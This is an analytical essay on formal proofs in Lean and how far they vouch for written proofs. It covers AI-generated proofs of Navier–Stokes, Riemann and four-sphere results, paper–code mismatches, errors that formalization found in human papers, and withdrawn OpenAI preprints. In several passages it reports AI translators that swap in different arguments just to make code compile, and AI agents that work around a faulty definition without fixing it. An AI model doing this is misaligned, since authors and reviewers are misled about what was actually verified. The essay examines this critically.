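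The authority is also easier to test. Most people will take Sutherland's or Rubinstein's word that the Riemann proof passed, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, which isn't possible with a referee's judgment that an argument is convincing. Human skeptics can still make one important check themselves, by reading Mathlib's statement and deciding whether it is the Riemann hypothesis.

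This seems a good reason to believe the theorem, but Friedman already believes theorems of this kind. It does not give him knowledge in his sense, which requires following the reasons. In Dutilh Novaes's dialogue, a skeptic can ask why a step holds. Running another kernel shows only that it does. Tao points out that the Riemann proof at least has a human author whom people can ask. But Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so for now there may be nobody who can answer some of those questions.

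## The view that a formal proof does not vouch for the written one

OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations as both a paper and Lean code. Lean accepted the code, and some people took this as a check of the paper too. Bastounis and colleagues argue that it was not, and that the written proof still needs the same peer review as any other. The question did not arise for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released about ten weeks later, because Alpöge published no paper with it.

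### Proving a theorem and translating a text

People use the word "autoformalization" for two tasks. In the first, the theorem already has a correct statement in Lean, and an AI system has to turn a prose proof into code that Lean accepts, without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument, and preserve its meaning. Code that compiles shows that the theorem has some proof, but only a translation of the whole text can show that the written proof is correct.

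Bastounis and colleagues describe the easier task as a loop in which the AI system drafts a Lean proof with the prose as a guide, compiles it and revises it until Lean accepts it. The loop does not reward staying close to the prose. If a written step is wrong, Lean will reject a faithful translation of it, so the system can finish only by finding a different argument, as ChatGPT did with the wrong factorization of x³ − x² − x + 1.

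A written proof and its formalization can also both be correct but use different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a correct proof that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is at least 0. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, where the sum becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of basis. It expands the sum into the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, each of which is a square because aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. This is arguably a better proof, but it does not establish that A is diagonal in some basis, which the written proof depends on.

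An author may not notice a substitution like this. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that mathematicians were using AI to convert their prose proofs to Lean, especially those who did not know Lean well. They can see that the code compiles, but they can't easily tell whether it still contains their argument.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. The official description lists four statements, A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

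OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the growing terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth while the speed grows without bound.

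A different model wrote the Lean code after the argument was found. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, working at once and using an unreleased internal OpenAI model, found the argument about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took another 17 hours to formalize the result in Lean and verify it.

OpenAI released the paper and the code together. A blog post from the next day, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), called this the neglected part of the story. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, which is reasonable because Lean checked the result. Scientific American wrote that OpenAI said Lean had certified the proof, "which all but guarantees its correctness". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the code as a formalization of the argument.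 OpenAI's description in the repository is more careful, calling the contents formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers.

Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest theorems in the code. Neither pair matched.

One estimate is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns smooth functions F(y₁, y₂) that repeat with period 1 in both variables and have an average of 0. The operator N takes the derivative of such a function in a fixed direction, N = (√2 − 1)∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂, and the lemma is about undoing N. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper's estimate, for each m, is

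‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

but the Lean version has m + 5 on the right in place of m + 4. This is weaker, because one has to control an extra derivative of F to get the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a small difference in how the two arguments add up a Fourier series, which expresses F as a sum of waves with frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Undoing N can magnify a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by about |k|ᵐ. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F makes the waves shrink like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms of the final sum are about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, these terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that works with fourth powers, so it needs one more derivative. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in other theorems in the code.

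The exponents in the written argument add up, so the paper's stronger estimate looks right. But that judgment comes from reading the argument, because the Lean theorem does not establish the stronger estimate.

The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. To show that w is 0, the paper restricts attention to a large region of size R, using a function χ that fades smoothly to 0 outside it, and bounds an error caused by the fading, |∫ π w·∇χ|. Let A measure the size of the gradient of w in that region, and let B measure the size of w itself. With some rearrangement, the two bounds are:

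| Version | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Paper | C[(B + 1)B^(1/2)/R + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)] |
| Lean | C[(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)] |

Both bounds have the same last term, but A appears only in the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues explain that A can't be removed using the paper's inequality between A and B, so the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean one.

They trace the difference to the paper's use of a published theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses a Sobolev inequality, which bounds the size of a function by the size of its gradient. The gradient introduces A. The proof then needs only an easier fact about Riesz transforms, which follows from their Fourier formula. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time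 and the paper's holds at almost every time.

If formal proofs may assume published results, OpenAI could have kept the cited result as an axiom. The actual code is better evidence for the theorem than such a proof would be, because it does not rely on the cited result. But Lean never checked whether the paper applies that result correctly, so the code is worse evidence for the written proof.

GPT-6 Astra Ultra took just over three minutes to report each mismatch. The prompts mentioned a suspected mistranslation, which may encourage a model to find one, but Bastounis and colleagues quote and explain the relevant code, so readers can check the comparison. They looked only briefly at OpenAI's proof of a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they think substantial mismatches are very likely there too.

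Neither mismatch casts doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem, since the kernel checked the steps that the code uses. The mismatches also don't show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that. The paper is more than 120 pages long, and two estimates are too few to tell how closely the rest of the code follows it.

Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they write that a correct formal proof "does not say anything about" whether the prose is correct. Suppose a reader thinks a new paper has a 60% chance of containing a correct proof, a 20% chance of containing a flawed proof of a true theorem, and a 20% chance of claiming a false result. A Lean proof of the result rules out the last case. If such a proof is equally likely in the other two cases, the chance that the written proof is correct rises to 75%. This gives the written proof some support,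 but a mathematician who wants to rely on it would still have to read it.

### Is faithful translation computable?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard translation can be, using the Solvability Complexity Index (SCI), which counts how many limits a computer needs to take to solve a problem.

A problem has index 0 if some program always finishes with the right answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, has index 1. No program can always answer it, but we can guess by running the given program for s steps and saying "no" unless it has stopped. As s grows, the guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but while the guess is "no", we can't always tell whether it will change later.

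Their example of a text to translate defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which a polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and expands (r + 1)² as r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the text makes sense only if n* exists.

Suppose the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no n*. A careless translation compiles anyway, because Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then takes n* to be 0 and r to be 1, and proves that 4 = 4.

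To avoid such mistakes, a translator would have to know whether n* exists. It can guess using two bounds, N and s, answering "yes" if some n up to N has no solution in which every x is at most s. Letting s grow while N stays fixed eliminates every n up to N that has a solution, and then letting N grow extends the search to every n. This takes two limits, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that one is not enough when k is at least 9, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always give the right answer. By adding more layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of n*, they get problems that need three limits, four limits and so on. No finite number of limits is enough for all of these problems, which is what they mean when they call faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

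The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know". Bastounis and colleagues plan to announce work on trustworthy translators later. Similarly, no program can decide every statement about whole numbers, but AI systems still proved the Riemann hypothesis.

A translator can also avoid deciding whether n* exists by making its existence part of the claim, as in "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for it". The translator can write this for any polynomial, and Lean will accept a proof only if it shows that n* exists. The impossibility result does not cover this option because it applies only to translators that must determine in advance whether the text makes sense.

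The theorem also doesn't explain what happened with Navier–Stokes. One estimate uses four extra derivatives and the other uses five, and a reader can notice that difference without solving the halting problem. The more likely cause is the loop described above, in which any proof that compiles counts as a success.

There is better evidence that translating whole texts is hard in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 declarations. Other AI systems did most of the faithfulness checks. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who looked at that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Paper2Lean's translations of optimization papers were far more faithful. The theorem applies equally to both systems,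 so the difference must have come from how people built and checked them.

### The exotic four-sphere

The paper and code for OpenAI's next famous result differed even more, but this time OpenAI pointed out the difference. The four-sphere is the four-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball. Two spaces are homeomorphic if there is a reversible map between them that is continuous in both directions, and diffeomorphic if some such map is also smooth in both directions. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that every smooth space homeomorphic to the four-sphere is also diffeomorphic to it. A counterexample is called an exotic four-sphere.

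On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released six papers, totaling about 465 pages, and a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the lead paper distinguishes its spaces from the standard sphere with an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. Equivalent spaces have the same invariant, so spaces with different invariants are not equivalent. The Lean proof uses another invariant, a count of objects called nonabelian monopoles, and applies it to one construction.

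The formal theorem covers only the existence of one exotic sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's release note leaves out the claim that there are infinitely many, the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant, and other results in the companion papers. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, a Chinese news report, lists further claims in the lead paper, including that any of its exotic spheres with a ball removed can't fit smoothly inside the standard four-sphere. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal proof may have problems.

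OpenAI had not run Lean or comparator when it added the files to its public repository, but GeekRadar reports that a public build has since accepted the theorem with only the standard axioms. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) examined the formal statement, which OpenAI had adapted from Mathlib's version of the conjecture. A search of 1,931 files (about 328,000 lines) found no `sorry` or declared axiom outside the comparator challenge.

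The auditors still want to examine the definitions used inside the proof. This isn't necessary for the theorem itself, because the final statement does not mention them. It would matter to anyone checking whether the monopole count in the code is the same as the one in the papers.

Kim Morrison helped define the "lasagna modules" that the lead paper uses to turn Khovanov homology into an invariant of four-dimensional spaces. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the method seemed to have worked, but noted, half-jokingly, that this route had no Lean proof, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The Lean proof shows that an exotic four-sphere exists, but the claim that lasagna modules can detect one still depends on the written proof.

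### When the written proof matters

A topologist who only needs to know that the smooth four-dimensional conjecture is false can cite the Lean theorem and ignore the papers. But an analyst who borrows the estimate with m + 4 derivatives from OpenAI's Lemma 8.6 has to trust the written proof or prove the estimate again. If m + 5 derivatives are enough, the analyst can use the Lean theorem. Finding out which uses of the lemma the formal proof supports requires reading the code.

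The written proof matters most to people who want to reuse its method, as number theorists hope to do with the Riemann proof. Bastounis and colleagues worry that people could accept a wrong prose proof because Lean had confirmed the theorem, and then misunderstand why it is true. Future AI systems might also learn from the mistaken prose. Bastounis and colleagues cite a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medalists, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

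One remedy is to write the prose from the Lean proof, as *Almost all primes are partially regular* did. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must then check this translation, which is just as hard. In principle that's true, but the reader can judge the new prose as an ordinary proof and, when a step is unclear, look up a correct version in the code. The main difficulty is probably that the code is so repetitive. Aryal estimated how much shorter formal proofs could be if they proved each repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% in Mathlib.

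Another remedy is to make the code follow the paper, as Theo's instructions require. Two formalizations of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, also stay close to written proofs. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) says that its code mainly follows a book of more than 500 pages by John Morgan and Gang Tian, which fills in the details of Perelman's much shorter papers. Chow and colleagues (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*, take the same general route, gradually smoothing a space and cutting it where singularities form. Such projects support the written arguments much more than a proof by a different method could. But code that mainly follows a book may still differ from it in places, so someone who relies on a particular lemma in the book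 would have to compare it with the code.

Morrison has started a blueprint for formalizing the lasagna route to the exotic four-sphere, and has invited mathematicians to correct it and AI users to help fill it in. The project is worth doing because it would show whether the method in the lead paper works. It would be wasted effort for someone who cares only whether the conjecture is true, because Lean has already accepted a proof that it is false.

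## What formalization found in accepted human proofs

A formal proof that takes a different route from the written proof can leave errors in the written one undetected, but people who follow the written proof step by step often find mistakes. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes an AI system built to work toward a formal classification of finite simple groups, distinguishes errors in published definitions or theorem statements from errors in published proofs. A theorem is often still true despite an error in its proof, but an error in its statement usually means the statement has to be changed.

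### Wrong steps in proofs of true theorems

The clearest case of a false step concerns the Morse lemma, a basic result about hyperbolic spaces. In these spaces triangles are thin, and a number δ measures how thin. The lemma states that a path that is close to being as short as possible stays near the true shortest path between its endpoints, however long it is. If λ and C measure how inefficient the path may be, then the distance between the two paths is at most

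K·λ²(C + δ)

for some constant K. Shchur (2013), in *A quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, gave a proof of this bound with K equal to about 37,700, and showed that only the constant could be improved. The *Journal of Functional Analysis* accepted the paper almost 11 months after receiving it.

Sébastien Gouëzel found the mistake a few years later, while he was building a library on hyperbolic spaces in the proof assistant Isabelle. Gouëzel and Shchur (2018), in *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, trace it to one inequality on page 829:

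Σ e^(−Xᵢ)(Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) dt

The numbers Xᵢ decrease as i grows, so each term on the left is the area of a rectangle whose base is the interval from Xᵢ to Xᵢ₋₁ and whose height is the maximum of e^(−t) on that interval. The rectangles cover more than the area under the curve, so the inequality points the wrong way. With just two numbers, X₀ = 10 and X₁ = 0, the left side is 10 and the right side is 1.

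The theorem was true, but Gouëzel and Shchur needed a more complicated argument to replace this step. They checked the new proof in Isabelle. The proof assistant also helped them lower the constant to 92, because they could change a number in one part of the proof and see at once whether a later part failed. They published the correction in the same journal in June 2019.

The mistake in the theory of divided powers was a misquoted theorem. Algebraists often want to use expressions like xⁿ/n! where they can't divide by n!. A divided power structure supplies substitutes that obey the same rules. In 1965 Norbert Roby published a proof that the algebra Γ_R(M), built from a ring R and an R-module M, carries such a structure. Crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, depends on this result.

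Antoine Chambert-Loir came across the error while working on material for Buzzard's Fermat project. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain that Roby had earlier proved a correct theorem about what happens when one enlarges the ring from R to S:

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M)

In Lemma 8 of the 1965 paper, he quoted it with Γ_S(M) on the right. This omits the step that turns M into a module over S, without which the right side doesn't generally make sense. Readers missed this for almost 60 years.

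Buzzard described the episode on his blog in December 2024. He had never doubted that somebody could repair the proof, because mathematicians had used crystalline cohomology so heavily since the 1970s that they would have noticed a real problem. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched a sound argument in the appendix to a book. It first treats modules with a basis, over a ring where one can safely pass to fractions and divide by n!, and then transfers the structure to the general case. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández followed this plan in about 900 lines of Lean. A year after Buzzard's post, their proof still assumed another of Roby's results as an axiom, so the repair was itself a partial formalization.

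Other faults affect only a boundary case. In October 2023, Terence Tao was formalizing his new preprint, which extends Maclaurin's inequality about averages of products to numbers that may be negative. One argument used ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)), which is infinite when n = 3 and k = 2. Tao reported on Mastodon that Lean had required a proof that n − 3 was positive, but he had only n > 2. The problem arose only for small n, so he treated those cases by a cruder method and adjusted some constants. No referee had approved the paper yet, so this is weaker evidence about accepted proofs than the Morse lemma example.

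*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a similar slip in a 2026 paper on when the sum of the terms 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is irrational. The paper is only partly human work, because an AI system had solved its best-known case. The faulty argument chooses an index R at which the sequence has a kind of peak, and takes P to be the last index before R with aₙ < eⁿ. It then relies on aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every n from P + 1 to R + 1. The peak condition ensures this at R + 1, and the choice of P ensures it below R, but the inequality can fail at R. One of LeanMarathon's AI agents noticed the gap during formalization. Another repaired it by weakening the lemma that selects P to allow P = R, and the theorem still holds.

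The Kepler conjecture is the largest of the early cases. The referees of Thomas Hales's original proof had said they were 99% certain it was correct. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) reports that formalization led to one major correction, and quotes Hales and colleagues as saying that they had also corrected "hundreds of small errors". The finished formal proof, which Hales puts at about 500,000 lines, confirmed the conjecture. Most mathematicians would probably not count many of the small corrections as mistakes, but the total gives some idea of how much a careful reader silently fixes.

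### Theorems that were false as printed

A more serious case comes from particle physics. The Standard Model has one Higgs doublet, a pair of complex fields, and a popular extension adds a second. The extended model makes physical sense only if its potential energy has a lower limit, a condition called stability. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a test for stability, and their paper became a standard reference. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) shows that the 2006 paper's main theorem on stability is false.

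The energy has the form

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k),

where K > 0 is the overall size of the fields and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how the two doublets relate to each other. The 2006 paper treats V as bounded below if, for every k, either J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is 0 and J₂(k) is at least 0. For any single k this is correct, because the K² term eventually dominates if J₄(k) is positive. But each k then has its own lower limit, and these limits can sink forever as k varies.

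Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It passes the test because J₄ is 0 only when k₁ = 1, and k₂ must then be 0. For k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) with a small angle θ, the minimum of V over K is −J₂²/(4J₄), which simplifies to −¼ cot²(θ/2). This is about −25 when θ = 0.2 and about −2,500 when θ = 0.02, and it keeps decreasing without limit as θ approaches 0, so V has no lower bound.

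The corrected condition requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single constant c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4c·J₄ at every k where J₂ is negative. The original in effect let c depend on k. Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because the original condition fails only for potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists check only the J₄ part. Nobody seems to have noticed the error in 20 years, and he had chosen the paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalize. As far as he knows, this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalization.

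In pure mathematics, most false statements found through formalization have been less interesting. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) provides the best count, covering 50 papers from one of the most selective journals. People wrote and reviewed the formal statements by hand, then had AI models audit each file several times. Seven of the 50 theorems (14%) were false as printed because their papers omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one.

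These seven theorems are false in the same sense that the extreme value theorem is false without the word "nonempty". A specialist would supply the missing words without thinking, and no one would retract a paper over the omission. Working from the corrected dataset, AxiomProver and other AI systems had formally proved 40 of the 50 theorems by October 2, so at least those 40 are true in their corrected form. The other ten may simply be harder to prove.

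Textbooks often make a similar omission in a standard lemma that Gouëzel and Shchur needed for the Morse lemma. This standard lemma replaces a rough path with a smoother one, and holds only if the path's endpoints are far enough apart. Textbooks leave out this condition because every application satisfies it.

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of fault.

| Fault | Where | What happened to the theorem |
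|---|---|---|
| False lemma | Morse lemma | True, but one step needed a new argument |
| Wrong citation | Divided powers | True, by an argument already sketched elsewhere |
| Boundary case in a proof | Tao's inequality; irrational sums | True after a small repair |
| Boundary case in a statement | Two Higgs doublets | False, and replaced by a more complicated condition |
| Missing hypothesis | Seven *Annals* theorems | False as printed, with mostly trivial additions needed |
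| Misprints and small slips | Kepler conjecture | Unaffected |

The categories overlap. For example, one could equally say that the physicists confused "for every k there is a constant" with "one constant works for every k". Still, the table shows that how bad a fault looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Roby's formula was meaningless as written but did no harm to the theory, while a condition that looked entirely reasonable made a main theorem false.

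### Mistakes in the source or in the translation

When a formalization breaks down, the mistake is often in the formalization rather than the published source. In the *Annals* project, AI audits of hand-written statements that a person had already reviewed found 11 files with mistakes made by the formalizers and seven where the mistake was in the paper.

*Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for formal proof, found a higher ratio of formalization errors to source errors in benchmarks for testing AI provers. The system disproved 22 of the benchmarks' formal statements, mostly because of errors in the formalization. Only one target in a benchmark drawn from research papers was already wrong in its source. A typical error was in a Putnam competition problem that asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. The formal statement contained `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided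 by 2.

With textbooks, it is harder to tell whether the book or the formalization is at fault, because an author may state an assumption once and rely on it for a whole chapter. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that AI agents often missed such assumptions and produced theorems that nobody could prove. In one case, an agent left out an essential condition at the end of a long definition, and later agents worked around the faulty definition instead of correcting it. Someone who looked only at the failed theorem might have concluded that the book was wrong.

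A good safeguard is to ask the author whether a suspected error is real. The project behind *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), an AI-assisted formalization of a probability textbook, sends each suspected error to the book's author and records a correction only if the author confirms it. This is slow, and impossible for many older books.

The number of errors found also depends on what counts as an error. LeanMarathon's largest run, on a 2026 paper about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, recorded 32 defects. In 26, the formal plan had departed from a sound argument. The other six were "source gaps", a label that covers both incomplete and false steps. One was a "routine calculation" that took about 14 lemmas in Lean, and another was the phrase "an induction gives", which took 22. If every such gap counted as an error, hardly any paper would be free of errors.

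Some real errors are never counted because they are fixed during formalization without anyone noticing. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how Aristotle fixed a broken definition while formalizing a draft proof by ChatGPT. The human authors discovered the gap only after the formal proof was complete, and had to translate the Lean code back into prose to see how Aristotle had avoided it. The same could easily happen with a human paper.

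### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most slips go unreported. In a mailing-list discussion with Paulson and colleagues, Manuel Eberl, who has formalized many proofs in Isabelle, called it at most a slight exaggeration that formalizing any non-trivial written proof will probably turn up mistakes, gaps or missing cases. Most are easy to fix, and people often reply that they are not really mistakes. He estimates that authors answer about half the time, even when he emails them politely about a more serious problem. He also pointed to a paper in an economics journal whose proof had no easy repair. Its authors eventually had to prove a stronger statement by a much more complicated argument.

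The cases that become famous are those that make a good story. Wheeler (2024) shared a *New Scientist* article about the divided powers error, headlined "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof", on a mailing list for users of the proof assistant Metamath. Wheeler saw it as support for the long-standing argument that formalization exposes errors nobody had noticed. That is fair, but a reader of the headline might not guess that no expert had thought the theory was in danger. Some people in the Lean community saw this problem early. In March 2019, after an article about one of Buzzard's talks used the word "crisis", Patrick Massot warned that insisting on a crisis would make ordinary mathematicians think people in the community were crackpots.

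The choice of projects biases the record in the other direction. People like to formalize famous theorems, which hundreds of experts have usually tested by using them. Anthropic had Claude produce a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The theorem held, as almost everyone expected, but that tells us little about an average recent paper that only a few people have read.

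Important theorems sometimes turn out to be unproved. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of errors in published proofs. It includes a theorem that appeared in the *Annals* in 1999 and was retracted in 2007, when its author wrote "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Another, published in *Inventiones Mathematicae* in 2005, became an open problem again in 2009. The list covers proof errors in general, not specifically those that proof assistants uncovered. Formalizers working through randomly chosen papers would presumably find some cases like these.

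The *Annals* dataset and the physics paper are more informative than the famous examples because nobody chose them in the hope of finding an error. But the *Annals* figure covers only errors in statements, and one physics paper is not enough to estimate a rate. Tooby-Smith worries that formalization would find errors in many physics papers, since this was one of the first that anyone had tried to formalize. He may be right, but finding an error gave him much more to write about than confirming the theorem would have.

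There seems to be no reliable count of errors per page, but large AI formalization projects could supply one. The system described in *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took about three weeks to turn 479 pages of mathematics, mostly from textbooks on real and convex analysis, into 153,853 lines of Lean with no missing proofs. If a project of this size logged every place where the formal version had to depart from the book, an expert could identify which changes corrected errors and work out how many errors a typical textbook chapter contains.

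### What this means for assuming published results

This record is somewhat reassuring for people who formalize a new paper while assuming the results it cites, because only the statement of an assumed theorem enters the formal proof. Someone who assumed the Morse lemma in 2015, or Roby's theorem in 1990, would have relied on a faulty published proof, but the fault would not have affected their conclusions because both theorems were true. In all the cases above where the fault was in the proof, the main theorem survived. The only main theorem that failed outright was in the physics paper, and it failed only on a boundary.

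The printed wording of a theorem deserves less trust than its substance. Suppose an author assumes five published theorems exactly as printed, and each has a 14% chance of lacking a necessary condition, as in the *Annals* sample. The chance that at least one assumption is false is then about 53%. A false assumption would often do no harm, but the author can't be sure without finding the missing condition.

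The *Annals* numbers suggest that authors should worry at least as much about miscopying a theorem as about errors in the original. AI audits work for both. They found all 18 problems in the dataset after human review had missed them, and no one has reported another since the dataset's release. An audit takes little work compared with proving the assumed theorems, so there is little excuse for skipping it.

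Authors should also be careful about which published results they assume without formalizing. The inequality on page 829 of Shchur's paper and the formula in Roby's Lemma 8 were both false, although the theorems they were used to prove were true. Mathematicians who use a paper's main theorem may notice if it is wrong, but they may never look at the lemmas behind it. Assuming one of those lemmas in a formalization is therefore much riskier than assuming the theorem.

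## What happened to OpenAI's partly formalized papers

Formalization exposed errors in human papers one at a time over many years. OpenAI's two large releases in 2026 offer a test on a much larger scale. The company released ten results on August 1, all with Lean proofs, and 722 papers on October 6, fewer than half of which had a formal proof of their main result. By early December it had withdrawn three of the October papers, none of which had Lean code. Nobody seems to have shown that a formalized main theorem from either release is false, although one mathematician disputes an August result.

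### How much of the October release had a formal proof

The 722 papers address 372 problems. The papers on one problem form a family, often a main paper with several companions. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them.

Published counts of how much was formalized look inconsistent. *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026), a French news report, states that 300 of the 719 main results left after the withdrawals, or about 42%, were formalized. Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He also counted 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

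The numbers are consistent if Buzzard's count of 290 theorems is actually a count of families. This seems likely, because he refers to one paper by a number that appears to match the numbering of the families.

| Unit | Total | With some Lean code | With a formal main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 722 (719 after withdrawals) | about 325 | 300 |
| Families | 372 | 290 | about 252 |

On this reading, more than three-quarters of the families have some code, but the average family has almost two papers and the code often covers only one. If Buzzard was counting papers, only about 35% would have a formal main theorem.

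A label on a family can therefore mislead readers. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) puts one Lean badge on a family that contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The family also includes separate papers on Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and other problems, and the badge does not show which of these Lean has checked.

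*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 families, found several other kinds of partial formalization. In a family on building computers out of fluid flows, the code covers only the "engineering lemmas" of four of the nine papers. In another, OpenAI formalized companion papers but not the main paper, although the companions depend on estimates in it. A reader would have to check whether the code proves those estimates or assumes them.

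Few people had tested the code itself. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Later that month, Aryal compiled 96 of the projects, which shows that they build but not that their statements are right. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that people had still not run all the necessary tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

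### The Lech paper

The number Buzzard used was 194, for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture. The conjecture is about local rings, which describe a geometric object near a single point. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how singular the object is there. It is 1 at a smooth point and 2 at the sharp cusp of the curve y² = x³. Lech conjectured that if R → S is a flat local map, which roughly means that S varies over R without sudden jumps, then

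e(R) ≤ e(S),

where e is the multiplicity.

OpenAI claims this in full generality in its paper, but the main theorem in the code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code proved more, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished and included whatever it had.

If that is right, the Lech code has a gap because of a deadline. But a formalization can also stop short because a step is wrong, and an outsider can't tell from the repository which happened.

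### Three withdrawals and one wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after the release, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error invalidated all three.

The mistake was in "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", a paper on a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture predicts that certain classes, which describe the topology of a space defined by polynomial equations, are algebraic, meaning that they come from smaller spaces also defined by polynomial equations. Weil classes occur on some highly symmetric spaces and have long been a hard test case.

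The argument relied on a classical theorem that applies only when a certain count is zero. The paper took a sign to be +1, although its own conventions make it −1. With the correct sign, the count is not zero, so the theorem does not apply and the construction fails. The other two papers, on Kuga–Satake correspondences and on the Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces, both reused this construction.

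The withdrawals do not show that the three claims are false, only that OpenAI no longer has a proof of them.

Fully formalizing the first paper would almost certainly have exposed the mistake, because Lean would have required a proof that the count was zero. Formalizing one of the other two would not have helped if OpenAI had assumed the construction as an axiom.

### The fourteen revisions

OpenAI also revised 14 papers on October 7, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Actu Alt Plus found that 10 of the 17 withdrawn or revised papers belonged to two families, one on minimal models of Kähler spaces and the other on Lipschitz heights. A mistake in one paper can easily recur in others in the same family, so the number of changed papers is not a count of separate errors.

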